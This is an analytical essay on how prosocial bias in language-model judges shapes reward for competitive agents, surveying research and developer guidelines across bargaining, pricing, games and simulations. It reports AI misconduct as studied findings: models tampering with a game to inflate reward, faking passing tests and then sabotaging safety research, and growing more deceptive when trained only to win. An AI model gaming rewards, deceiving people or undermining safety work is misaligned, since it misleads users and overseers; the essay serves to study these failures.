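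Kwon and colleagues used three examples to get GPT-3 to reward tough bargaining, so instructions can work, but they don't always. Lu and colleagues told GPT-4o to act as a purely self-interested participant and earn as many points as possible. As the second player, it still cooperated whenever the first player had cooperated, although defecting always earned more points. When the first player had defected, its cooperation rate rose from 2% to 34%.

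Lu and colleagues tested GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and limited its answers to 20 characters, which left no room to reason. The reasoning models o3-mini and o4-mini almost never cooperated in the same game, even without the instruction to be selfish. A judge that reasons before giving its verdict may therefore follow a stated objective more closely. But instructions can backfire. When Pires and colleagues asked for more cooperation, they got judges that approved of helping anyone, so the designer should run the audit again after changing the prompt.

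### Asking only about what nobody can compute

If the environment already records the agent's payoff, a designer can use that record and ask the judge to rate only the rest. Wang (2024) took this approach in *Towards Socially and Morally Aware RL agent*, using GPT-3.5, a model now long out of date. The agent had to collect a key and reach an exit on a small grid. The environment gave a reward of 100 for reaching the exit and a small penalty for each step, while GPT-3.5 rated the side effects of touching objects on a scale from −10 to 10. A vase stood on the shortest route. After ordinary training, the agent ran into the vase 215 times in 300 test episodes. With GPT-3.5's ratings included in the reward, it never did.

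Two of Wang's other experiments show what can go wrong. In one, the agent had to either break ten vases or kill a person. GPT-3.5 rated a broken vase at −3 and a death at −10, the bottom of the scale, so breaking all ten vases lowered the reward by 30 and killing the person lowered it by only 10. Wang corrected this by having GPT-3.5 also compare whole episodes and adding a small bonus to the one it preferred. In the other experiment, the agent only had to reach an exit, but it could use a shower, a hamburger and a change of clothes along the way. When the prompt described the setting as private, GPT-3.5 gave positive ratings for using all three, and the agent learned to seek them out.

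The second problem is the bonus for approved acts again, and a designer can avoid it by letting the judge subtract from the reward but never add to it. The first is harder to fix because somebody has to set the penalty for a violation in the same units as the payoff. If the penalty for a false statement is equivalent to $200 and the lie raises the car's price by $300, training will teach the seller's agent to lie. Cancelling the whole reward for an episode with a proven lie removes that incentive, as long as the judge catches enough lies.

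Narrow questions also leave less room for bias, but they don't eliminate it. A judge biased against hard bargaining might still label an honest refusal as misleading. The designer can check for this by including episodes of tough but truthful bargaining in the audit and counting how many the judge wrongly labels as misleading.

### Changing the feedback instead of the reward

Some systems ask a language model to write the agent's policy as a program instead of training a network on rewards. They run the program and show the model the results so that it can write a better one. In Gallego (2026), *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote policies this way for ten agents in the Cleanup game described earlier and in Gathering, where agents collect apples and can knock each other out of play. After each of three rounds of revision, the model received either the average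 reward per agent or that reward together with measures of efficiency, equality, sustainability and peace. The instruction was always to maximise reward per agent, and the social measures were provided only as information.

In Cleanup, the extra information raised the group's reward per step from 1.79 to 2.75 with Gemini and from 1.14 to 1.37 with Claude. Equality rose too. In Gathering, reward hardly changed. Gallego attributes the difference to Cleanup's average reward, which is low both when too few agents clean, because apples stop growing, and when too many do, because agents lose points by cleaning. The model can't tell from the reward which mistake it made. Low sustainability suggests too little cleaning and low equality suggests too much, so the model can use the added measures to tell whether to increase or reduce cleaning.

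This uses social information without changing the objective, which should appeal to both sides. The evidence is thin, though. Each setting had only three independent runs, and for Gemini in Cleanup the ranges overlapped (1.16 to 2.57 without the measures, 1.44 to 3.49 with them). More importantly, all ten agents ran the same program, so there was no selfish opponent. Maximising their average reward also maximises the group's total, so the task had no conflict between an agent and its group. It is still unknown whether a model given an equality score would write a less aggressive program for a competitive task.

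Good scores on social measures don't prove good conduct either. When Gallego prompted Claude Opus 4.6 to attack the system, it found five ways to tamper with the game. Some multiplied the reward by a factor of up to 59 and also improved the social measures.

### Fine-tuning towards selfish or moral preferences

Instead of describing a preference in the prompt, a designer can train it into the model. Lu and colleagues made two versions of GPT-4o, each from 400 worked examples of the sequential prisoner's dilemma. A formula supplied the right answers. For the selfish version, it was the player's own expected payoff, given how often people cooperate. For the moral version it was

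U = (1 − κ) × own expected payoff + κ × own payoff if the other player used the same strategy,

with κ set to 0.5. The second term is a version of Kant's question of what would happen if everyone acted this way. It differs from concern for the other player, whose payoff does not appear in the formula.

In the sequential game, this formula usually recommends conditional cooperation. Two players who both start by cooperating and answer cooperation with cooperation never have to respond to a defection, so the moral term does not affect that choice, and the player's own payoff favours defecting. The moral version learned roughly this strategy, cooperating 89% of the time after cooperation and 6% after defection. All of its cooperation after defection came from one set of payoffs, in which taking turns to exploit each other would have yielded higher payoffs than steady cooperation.

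The selfish version learned less well. It correctly defected every time as the second player, but it also cooperated every time as the first, even though its stated beliefs about its opponents made defecting the better choice. Lu and colleagues trace this to the training examples, many of which had payoffs that made it right to cooperate first. In the ultimatum game, which the training did not include, the selfish version refused the worst offer every time, earning 10 points when accepting would have earned it 15. Untuned GPT-4o accepted the same offer 54% of the time, so the training made the model worse at earning points in this game.

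Lu and colleagues also tested pairs of each version in the pricing market that Fish and colleagues used. The competitive price was 1.473 and the monopoly price was 1.925. These are average prices over the last 20 of 300 rounds.

| Two sellers | Prompt stressing long-run profit | Prompt stressing undercutting |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned GPT-4o | 1.838 | 1.528 |
| Selfish version | 1.726 | 1.475 |
| Moral version | 1.639 | 1.436 |

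Both versions charged less than untuned GPT-4o, and the moral version charged least. Lu and colleagues consider its low prices consistent with Kantian preferences, but the formula implies a high price. A seller who asks what it would earn if its competitor charged the same price should choose the monopoly price, because that common price yields the highest profit. The moral version must therefore have learned something other than the formula, perhaps a general pattern of how moral sellers behave. With three runs per condition, chance may also have played a part.

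These models played the games, but a designer could fine-tune a judge by the same method, computing the correct verdict from the payoffs. Given the selfish version's mistakes, the designer should probably train the judge on many kinds of game and keep some out of training for the audit. Changing the model's internal activity directly, as Lekeas and Stamatopoulos did with one small model, would be even harder to rely on.

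### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

In potential-based shaping, the one kind of bonus guaranteed never to change which policy is best, the judge rates situations instead of acts. Its rating of a situation s is the potential, Φ(s), and when the agent moves from s to a new situation s′, it receives the ordinary reward plus

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Suppose Φ is 2 when a negotiation is friendly and 0 when it isn't, and γ is 1. An agent that makes an unfriendly negotiation friendly gains 2. If it then insults the buyer, it loses 2, and an apology earns the 2 back. Repeating the insult and apology gains it nothing overall, whereas a plain bonus for every apology would reward it each time.

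The same cancellation happens over a whole episode. Each situation between the start and the end adds its rating once and subtracts it once. After T steps, from a start s₀ to a final situation z, what remains is

γᵀΦ(z) − Φ(s₀).

If the designer sets Φ to zero for every final situation, the total added reward is −Φ(s₀). The agent's actions can't change this amount, so every policy's return shifts equally and the best policy stays the best. In the example, the agent gives back its 2 points when the negotiation ends.

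Shaping preserves equilibria for the same reason. When the other players' policies are fixed, shaping adds the same constant to each of a player's options, so the player's best reply doesn't change. Policies that were best replies to one another therefore remain so. Keddouri, Houhou and colleagues (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Stabilisation of LLM-Augmented Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, credit the single-agent proof to Ng and colleagues (1999) and the extension to Nash equilibria to Devlin and Kudenko (2012).

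A judge's bias therefore can't permanently distort the agent if it enters only through Φ. But the guarantee rules out any lasting prosocial benefit too. Mutual defection is still the only equilibrium of a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, however highly the judge rates cooperation. In a stag hunt, both equilibria remain, but shaping might help learners find the better one by changing what they try early on. A designer who wants reciprocity to last in a social dilemma has to change the objective or the learning rule, as Advantage Alignment does.

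The method also requires more work from the judge, which must rate situations during the episode. The final potential has to be zero, so a rating given only at the end would have no effect.

Its ratings must also stay the same throughout training. In the July 2026 study by Keddouri and colleagues, a small Qwen model turned an operator's instruction, such as avoiding collisions, into five weights that determined Φ. The table shows how often teams of three agents succeeded at two cooperative tasks, averaged over five training runs. In one task, each agent had to cover a different landmark, and in the other, the agents had to gather food too heavy for one of them.

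| Shaping | Landmarks | Food |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.4% | 0.1% |
| New weights every episode | 15.2% | 95.0% |
| New weights, smoothed over time | 86.7% | 95.9% |

The agents learned from a store of up to 5,000 past episodes. When the weights changed every episode, the stored rewards came from thousands of different potentials and no longer cancelled out. On the landmark task, the agents did far worse than with no shaping, even though the shaping was only about a twentieth the size of the ordinary reward. The drop was much smaller, from 80.0% to 75.2%, with a simpler learning algorithm. Asking for new weights every episode is an extreme case, as Keddouri and colleagues acknowledge. Still, the same kind of inconsistency arises if a judge rates the same situation differently from one call to the next, or if the developer upgrades the judge partway through training.

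The food task shows the limits of the guarantee. In theory, shaping left the best policy unchanged, yet it took the agents from almost never succeeding to nearly always succeeding, because without it they rarely found food to learn from. The policy agents learn in limited time can differ greatly from the best one, so a judge's bias in Φ could also affect an agent that stops training early. Keddouri and colleagues could not observe this because they studied only cooperative tasks.

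### What agents do when only winning counts

A judge that gives lopsided deals low scores may also give low scores to the lies that produce some of them. If a designer replaces it with a signal that rewards only winning, the agent may win more, but it may also start using tactics its principal would not accept.

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over an audience. The models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news. A model wrote two versions of each item, and 20 people simulated by GPT-4o-mini chose between them. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on the version that most of the audience preferred. In a variant, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments. They prompted the models to stay truthful.

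The table gives results for the variant. The second column shows how far the trained model's win rate against the untrained version exceeded 50%. The last two columns show how often GPT-4o, which had access to the original product description, biography or article, found false or misleading claims.

| Task and model | Win rate above 50% | Misleading before | Misleading after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | +0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
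| Sales, Llama | +5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | +3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | +4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | +7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | +2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Misleading claims rose in five of the six cases. Populist rhetoric and encouragement of unsafe behaviour also increased for both models. In one example, a trained model told customers that a watch case was silicone, though the product description didn't say so. People also preferred the trained Llama's sales text in 56% of 925 comparisons.

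El and Zou's headline figures sound more dramatic than the results in their table. The 188.6% rise in disinformation is an increase from 1.7% to 4.8%, and the abstract pairs a 6.3% gain in sales from one training method with a 14% rise in deception from another. The link between success and deception is also weak. Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading but won almost no extra customers, while Llama's posts became more accurate and won more readers. Training on randomly chosen messages would show how much of the change came from competition and how much from fine-tuning itself.

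The simulated customers saw only the pitches, so they could not know that the silicone was invented, and a persuasive lie could earn the same reward as a persuasive truth. GPT-4o could tell the two apart because it had the product description, and designers could have built the same check into the reward. The experiment shows the harm of removing every consideration except winning, which is more than correcting a prosocial bias requires.

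### Older evidence from text games

Researchers had measured the conflict between scoring well and behaving well before language models were commonly used as judges. In *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2021) labelled the morally significant actions in 25 text adventures from the 1980s by reading more than 400,000 lines of source code. In expert solutions to these games, 17.2% of the actions that earned points were immoral by their labels. They used a language model trained on ethical judgements to steer a game-playing agent away from actions the model classified as immoral. The agent behaved better and scored about as well as before.

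That result counts against a simple trade-off. Agents of the time tended to get stuck early in such games, so the researchers also started theirs 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the way through each expert solution. With these extra starting points, a baseline agent met more than three times as many different labelled situations. However, the labels marked any action with a bad aspect, even if other considerations could outweigh it. Hendrycks and colleagues adopted this rule to make labelling consistent, but a judge that applied it to a competitive game would penalise many legal moves.

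In 2023, *Do the Rewards Justify the Means?* by Pan and colleagues introduced MACHIAVELLI, a larger benchmark of 134 choose-your-own-adventure games with labels for harms such as deception and the pursuit of power. Agents trained to score points tended to behave worse, but using language models to steer agents improved the balance between points and conduct, and some agents did better than others on both. In both benchmarks, rewards for progress often favoured misconduct, and better design recovered much of the loss.

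### Whether misconduct spreads beyond the task

Designers might accept a model that bargains harder, but not one that becomes dishonest everywhere. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models to write insecure code without telling the user. The models then sometimes gave harmful or deceptive answers to questions unrelated to code. This effect disappeared when the users in the training examples had asked for insecure code for a security class. Because the code was the same, the spread of bad behavior seems to have depended on what writing the code implied about the model's intentions.

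Anthropic reported a similar result with reinforcement learning in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). A model learned to cheat on programming tasks by making failed tests appear to pass. As it did, it also became more willing to sabotage safety research and cooperate with malicious users. When the training prompt said this cheating was acceptable, the model still learned to cheat, but most of the wider misconduct did not appear.

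For a competitive task, the designer therefore has reason to tell both the judge and the agent what the rules allow. Telling the judge that hard bargaining is permitted corrects the reward. Telling the agent so during training may keep it from learning that it is a system that breaks rules. The permission should cover only what the principal allows, since permission to deceive would still produce an agent that deceives in its task. Other defences have drawbacks too. El and Zou cite a 2025 study by Kaczér and colleagues in which penalising a model for drifting from its original behaviour reduced the spread of misbehaviour but also worsened the model's performance.

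Both experiments trained models to do something deceptive or dishonest. Neither shows that honest competitive play, such as refusing a low offer or playing to win at chess, spreads in the same way. El and Zou don't show this either, because they measured misconduct only within the tasks they trained on, and much of it was deception.

The closest test is by Lu and colleagues, who trained a model on selfish choices that involved no lies. In dilemmas about self-driving cars, the selfish version always said that the car should sacrifice its passenger to save ten pedestrians, as did the moral version and untuned GPT-4o. They also report safety tests on a fine-tuned model, which resisted 84% of attempts to talk it out of its safety rules, compared with 22% for untuned GPT-4o, and refused fewer harmless requests. But they don't say whether this was the selfish version or the moral one, so these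 tests don't show how training on selfish choices affects safety.

Competition and deception are hard to separate in practice, because agents trained on selfish rewards learn to lie whenever lying increases their reward. The greedy agents that insisted scissors beat rock learned to do so from their own payoffs alone. Researchers could separate the two by training one model on a game without messages, such as Split No-Comm, and another on a version in which players can talk and lie without penalty. If only the second model behaved worse on unrelated tasks, the cause would be the lying. If both did, designers would have a reason to worry about competitive rewards themselves.

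## Which tasks call for correcting the bias and which for keeping it

A chess program, a salary negotiator and a fishing agent could all learn from the same biased judge, but the bias would affect each differently. Before deciding whether to remove the bias, a designer can ask six questions about the task.

- What did the principal ask for? If they wanted a fair outcome, a judge that favours one is doing its job.
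- Do fair rules limit the contest? An opponent who agreed to the rules and can leave has less to complain about after losing.
- Who bears the cost of winning? It may fall on the opponent, on outsiders, or on the principal in later dealings.
- Can others exploit generosity? If they can, the least considerate parties will collect most of what the agent gives away.
- Can the designer measure the group's welfare? If so, the designer can put it into the reward openly.
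- Would the agent's habits carry into other tasks? This matters little for a program that only plays chess and a lot for a general assistant.

The table gives short answers to the first five questions for five tasks. The answer to the sixth depends on what other work the model does.

| Task | What the principal wants | Do fair rules limit the contest? | Who pays when the agent wins | Can others exploit generosity? | Can the designer measure the group's welfare? |
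|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board game | to win | yes | an opponent who agreed to play | yes | yes, but in a zero-sum game the total never changes |
| Salary negotiation | good terms for one user | partly | the employer | yes | partly |
| Fishery or road network | one user's gain, or the group's total | only where quotas or charges exist | everyone who shares the resource | yes, unless one principal runs every agent | often |
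| Rival sellers | profit | partly, through competition law | the rival, while buyers gain | yes | only with data on costs and demand |
| Simulation of people | accuracy | there is no contest | nobody directly | no | not relevant |

### Whether a competitive role excuses harsh conduct

The philosopher Arthur Applbaum examines lawyers, officials and businesspeople who claim their jobs permit them to do things that would otherwise be wrong. His *Ethics for Adversaries* (1999) begins with Charles-Henri Sanson, the executioner of Paris, who, as a professional duty, served Louis XVI, later executed him, and then executed members of each faction that lost power during the Revolution.

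One defence of such roles is that they change what an act is, so that a lawyer who misleads a jury is practising advocacy and not lying. Applbaum replies that the old description still applies, because the lawyer has still intentionally given the jury a false belief. He also considers defences based on consent, fair play and the good results of adversarial systems, and concludes that they justify much less than professionals suppose. Institutions ordinarily can't make a wrong act permissible by creating a job that involves it.

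This permits more competitive conduct than it might seem to. Refusing a low offer or taking an opponent's queen in chess wrongs nobody, so an agent needs no special permission for either. But inventing a rival job offer wrongs the employer who believes it, even if negotiators call it bluffing.

Joseph Heath, another philosopher, gives competition a stronger defence in *Morality, Competition, and the Firm* (2014). Sellers who undercut each other are in a prisoner's dilemma, and they would all earn more by keeping prices high. Heath argues that society has good reason to leave them in it, because buyers benefit. A firm may therefore take a rival's customers without weighing the rival's losses. But if competition is acceptable because it benefits outsiders, a firm can't use it to excuse profits from pollution, from buyers' ignorance or from keeping new competitors out, even where the law allows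 them.

The two approaches can conflict when a tactic wrongs someone but improves results overall. Suppose aggressive questioning discredits some truthful witnesses but exposes enough liars to make verdicts more accurate. An argument like Heath's could permit such questioning, while on Applbaum's view the truthful witnesses would still have a complaint.

Heath's approach is also harder for a judge to apply, because the judge must know what a contest is for and whether a tactic serves that purpose. Correcting one market failure can make another worse. For example, ending a polluter's monopoly lowers prices but may increase pollution, because competing firms would sell more than the monopolist did. Still, neither philosopher's argument gives a designer a reason to reward an agent for letting its opponent win.

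### What developers say about the other side

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) distinguishes principals, on whose behalf Claude acts, from others whose interests still deserve weight. In a negotiation, for example, Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other party "but without representing their interests".

This comes close to giving the other side's payoff a weight of zero while limiting how the agent pursues its own. The weight can't always be zero, because Anthropic also wants Claude to keep caring about the wellbeing of people it doesn't represent. Anthropic gives no numbers, but one reasonable reading is that when Claude negotiates a salary for a job candidate, it should ignore an extra $500 for the employer but still consider serious harm to the person on the other side.

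Anthropic wants Claude to basically never lie to or actively deceive anyone it deals with, even through white lies or misleading emphasis. Claude may withhold information, however, so when it negotiates a salary for a user, it can decline to reveal the lowest figure the user would accept as long as it doesn't state a false one. Anthropic also asks Claude to be courteous to other AI agents that are courteous in return, and allows it to be suspicious of those that turn hostile, which resembles conditional cooperation.

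OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) also protects third parties from deception, but it gives users and developers more control. The assistant should not mislead third parties unless it is explicitly instructed to. An explicit order to bluff might therefore permit a lie, but a request to bargain hard would not. OpenAI warns, however, that using its models to mislead others may break its usage policies. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list later revisions of the Model Spec in December 2025 and August 2026 but don't mention a change to this rule. Under another rule, which users cannot override, the assistant should favour methods that disrupt non-users as little as possible, which would count against booking a table at every restaurant in town.

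OpenAI also allows a small prosocial leaning, in that the assistant should assume, without evidence to the contrary, that users have a weak preference for kindness and human flourishing. This assumption must never override an instruction. A judge that followed the same principle would lean towards fairness when the objective was vague and stop once the designer asked for the highest price. Judges may not stop when instructed, however. As a player, GPT-4o kept reciprocating cooperation after Lu and colleagues had told it to be selfish.

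These documents describe what the companies intend, and both companies admit that their models fall short. Anthropic wrote its constitution for general-access models and notes that some specialised ones don't fully fit it. A designer can't assume that a model will apply the documents' rules when it scores another agent.

### A board game

In chess, the principal usually wants to win, the rules protect both players, and nobody outside the game loses. So the designer should use the game's result as the reward rather than a judge's score. If a judge is needed, the most important bias to remove is its dislike of inequality, which can make an agent prefer a draw to a win. A bonus for friendly acts can do the same. Giving weight to the opponent's payoff does not change the best play as long as that weight stays below 1.

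With more than two players, that last result depends on whose payoffs the judge counts. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative Agents*, part of an online course, mentions Diplomacy, a board game of alliances that is zero-sum overall but contains smaller games in which some players can gain together. Suppose an agent can betray its ally, gaining 2 points while the ally loses 3 and a third player gains 1. If the judge weights both other players' payoffs by *a*, it scores the betrayal at 2 − 3*a* + *a*, or 2 − 2*a*, which is positive for any *a* below 1. If it counts only the ally's payoff, perhaps because the transcript contains only the allies' messages, the score is 2 − 3*a*. That is negative when *a* is above 2/3, so the agent learns to stay loyal even when loyalty makes it lose the game.

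Some principals don't want an agent that plays to win. For example, a parent who wants a program to teach a child chess would probably prefer close games to a quick defeat every time. The designer should write that preference into the objective and not rely on the judge's prosocial bias to supply it. Whether or not the goal is to win, a judge can check the players' chat for abuse.

### A salary negotiation for one user

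Suppose a user would accept $76,000 a year and the employer would pay up to $90,000. A judge biased toward equal gains scores $83,000 highest. If a tougher agent would have negotiated $88,000, and the salary rises 3% a year, the bias costs the user about $26,500 over five years.

All three forms of the bias can hurt a user whose agent is negotiating their salary. Even a weak concern for the employer's payoff lowers the agent's demands, dislike of inequality pulls the salary towards the middle of the range, and a bonus for compromise rewards unnecessary concessions. A judge that rewards a good relationship may help, since the user will have to work with the employer, but the user should decide how much that relationship is worth.

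The designer can ask users how much they value each outcome. A user might give up $1,000 a year to avoid an unpleasant negotiation and value each weekly day of remote work at $2,500. The reward can then be the contract's value by these figures, minus the value of the user's best alternative. Only the checks for false statements and abuse need a judge.

The case for correcting the bias is weaker when the agent represents a large employer and the applicant badly needs work, because each dollar matters more to the applicant than to the employer. But a minimum offer set by the employer or a minimum wage set by law would protect every applicant, while a judge's bias protects only those who happen to meet an agent that learned from it. Supporters of the bias can answer that it still helps those applicants, even if by accident, and that an employer that wants cheap labour won't set a generous minimum.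 That answer is persuasive where the law is weak, but the employer can also replace the judge as soon as it notices the cost.

### A shared fishery or road network

The right reward for a shared resource depends on who the principal is. A reward summed across all agents suits a city that runs every navigation agent and wants the shortest total travel time, but it doesn't suit a single driver who wants to get to work.

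Suppose a town has two roads to its business district. The long road always takes 60 minutes. The short road takes 60 minutes if everyone uses it and proportionately less if fewer people do. Selfish agents all choose the short road because it is never slower, so every trip takes 60 minutes. If half the agents took the long road, the short one would take 30 minutes and the average trip would fall to 45.

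Now suppose that 30% of the cars have agents that count other drivers' delays as much as their own. These agents all take the long road. The short road then takes 42 minutes, and the average for the whole town falls to about 47 minutes. But the considerate agents' users still travel for 60 minutes, and each could save 18 minutes by switching to a selfish agent. A congestion charge would give the selfish agents a reason to use the long road too.

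Among these tasks, the case for keeping some concern for the group is strongest where a city can't charge drivers or a fishery can't enforce a quota. The losses fall on people who never agreed to compete and may have no contract covering them. The reward should count the measured effect on the group, such as added delay or damage to the fish stock, rather than a bonus for small catches, which can starve agents when fish are plentiful. It should also favour restraint mainly when others show it. A boat owner should know that the agent will sometimes catch less than it could, because the owner bears the loss.

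The judge's prosocial bias can also cover effects the designer didn't think to measure, such as a navigation agent sending hundreds of cars past a school. So a designer who adds a measured group term need not remove all of the bias.

### Rival sellers setting prices

When agents compete as sellers, one that looks selfish may serve outsiders better. Concern for a competitor's profit, a preference for equal market shares and a bonus for "stable" prices all encourage sellers to charge more. Heath's argument supports removing these biases, because competition between sellers is meant to benefit buyers. The designer should reward each agent for its own profit and tell the judge to ignore the competitor's. The designer can keep the agents' concern for buyers through rules against misleading them or selling them unsafe goods.

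This correction will not stop patient, self-interested sellers from keeping prices high. A penalty for overcharging helped in Garra's experiment, but a seller's owner benefits from high prices and has little reason to add one. Competition authorities are better placed to require one.

### A simulation of human behaviour

Suppose a government uses language models to simulate local fishing crews and find out whether a lake needs a quota. If the models show more restraint than people would, the simulated fish stock survives without a quota, so the government doesn't set one and the real crews empty the lake. Even a benign bias is an error here, because the government asked for an accurate prediction. Qwen 2.5 7B, for example, cooperated far more often than people did in Gao and Raffo's experiment. A model with no generosity would also be wrong, since people do cooperate and turn down unfair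 offers even when they would gain by accepting.

The designer should reward the agent for predicting recorded human choices, whatever the payoffs. The obvious score is one point for each choice that matches a person's, but this score has its own bias. If people cooperate 56.1% of the time, as those with fixed partners did in Gao and Raffo's experiment, an agent that always cooperates matches 56.1% of their choices. One that cooperates at random as often as people do matches only 0.561² + 0.439², or about 51%. The score would therefore train a perfect cooperator even with no prosocial bias anywhere. A better reward is

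log q,

where q is the probability that the agent gave to the choice the person actually made. The average of this reward is highest when the agent's probabilities equal the rates at which people make each choice.

Matching the average cooperation rate is still not enough. Suppose that 56% of people always cooperate and the rest never do. In about 31% of random pairs, both people will cooperate for ten rounds in a row. If every person instead cooperates at random 56% of the time, almost no pair will do so. The agents therefore have to predict each choice from the same person's earlier choices and from what their partner did. Using a language model to judge whether the behaviour looks human would reintroduce the bias if the model overestimates how kind people are.

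Accurately simulated people will sometimes lie. Anthropic does not count a statement as dishonest when both speakers know it isn't sincere, as in role-play, so its honesty rules allow this. But the company also believes that training a model in even quite narrow behaviour often has broad effects on how it understands itself, so a designer who trains a model to imitate people who cheat should not use it for other work.

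### Rewarding the result and constraining the means

One proposal for competitive tasks is to reward the agent only for achieving its principal's objective and to treat honesty, lawfulness and care for outsiders as constraints. Anthropic compares Claude to a contractor who builds what clients want but won't violate the safety codes that protect other people.

An agent trained with a limit on lying can keep everything it wins honestly, whereas an agent that gives weight to the other side's payoff may give up money in any deal. To train the first kind, the designer sets the limit, such as a lie in at most one negotiation in 1,000, and subtracts a penalty from the agent's reward for each lie the judge detects. After each batch of negotiations, the designer raises the penalty if lies exceed the limit and lowers it if they fall well below. The designer then doesn't have to decide in advance how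 many dollars a lie should cost the agent, but does need an independent estimate of how many lies the judge misses.

Suppose a lie gains an agent $300 and the judge catches one lie in four. A fixed penalty must exceed $1,200 to deter the lie. Cancelling the whole reward for the negotiation deters it only if an honest deal would have been worth more than $900, so an agent could still learn to lie in smaller deals.

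False alarms can bring back the original bias. With a $1,200 penalty, a judge that wrongly detects a lie in 5% of honest but tough negotiations takes an average of $60 off the reward for bargaining hard. The agent will bargain softly whenever toughness would gain it less than $60. The designer can measure the false-alarm rate with an audit and raise the judge's standard of proof, although the judge will then miss more lies.

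A more basic objection is that nobody can list every constraint in advance, for the same reason that contracts are incomplete. Suppose a recruiter misreads a budget and offers $98,000 for a job with a limit of $89,000, and the agent has seen the correct figure. The agent can accept at once without lying or breaking any of the designer's rules, but a considerate agent might point out the mistake.

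Anthropic makes a general version of this objection. It has a short list of things Claude must never do, but calls the list a backstop and relies mainly on the model's judgement and character, because rules often don't cover the situations that arise. It also expects good judgement combined with a few well-understood rules to generalise better than unexplained constraints. Anthropic describes this as its present understanding, and the experiments on misconduct spreading from one task to others don't settle whether this view applies to honest competition.

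Even if Anthropic is right, a biased judge may not produce the character Anthropic has in mind. A judge that rewards even splits teaches an agent to ask for less whether or not a recruiter has made a mistake, so the agent doesn't learn to notice the mistake.

Critics of the bias reply that it can betray users who don't know about it, since they believe the agent is doing its best for them and have no reason to check. OpenAI and Anthropic both forbid deliberate versions of this. OpenAI bars its models from pursuing goals that their instructions don't entail, and from acting directly to benefit humanity unless explicitly told to. *Our approach to the Model Spec* gives a reason for caution, which is that if OpenAI trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's view of what is good for society, it would be deciding moral questions for a very large number of people. Anthropic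 lets Claude openly decline part of a task, but not do the task badly while implying that this is its best work. Neither rule would easily catch an agent that concedes too much because of a biased reward, since the agent may have no hidden goal to disclose.

Telling users about an agent's prosocial bias would answer the objection that it betrays them, but many might then choose another agent. The Cooperative AI Foundation expects most people and companies to prefer an assistant that negotiates good deals for them over one that always puts the common good first. It also asks its students why companies would avoid training agents to dislike inequality unless they faced outside pressure and had agreements with each other.

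A narrower promise, that the agent will never exploit an obvious mistake, might keep more users. Many people would probably accept this limit because they will sometimes make such mistakes themselves, especially if other people's agents followed the same rule.
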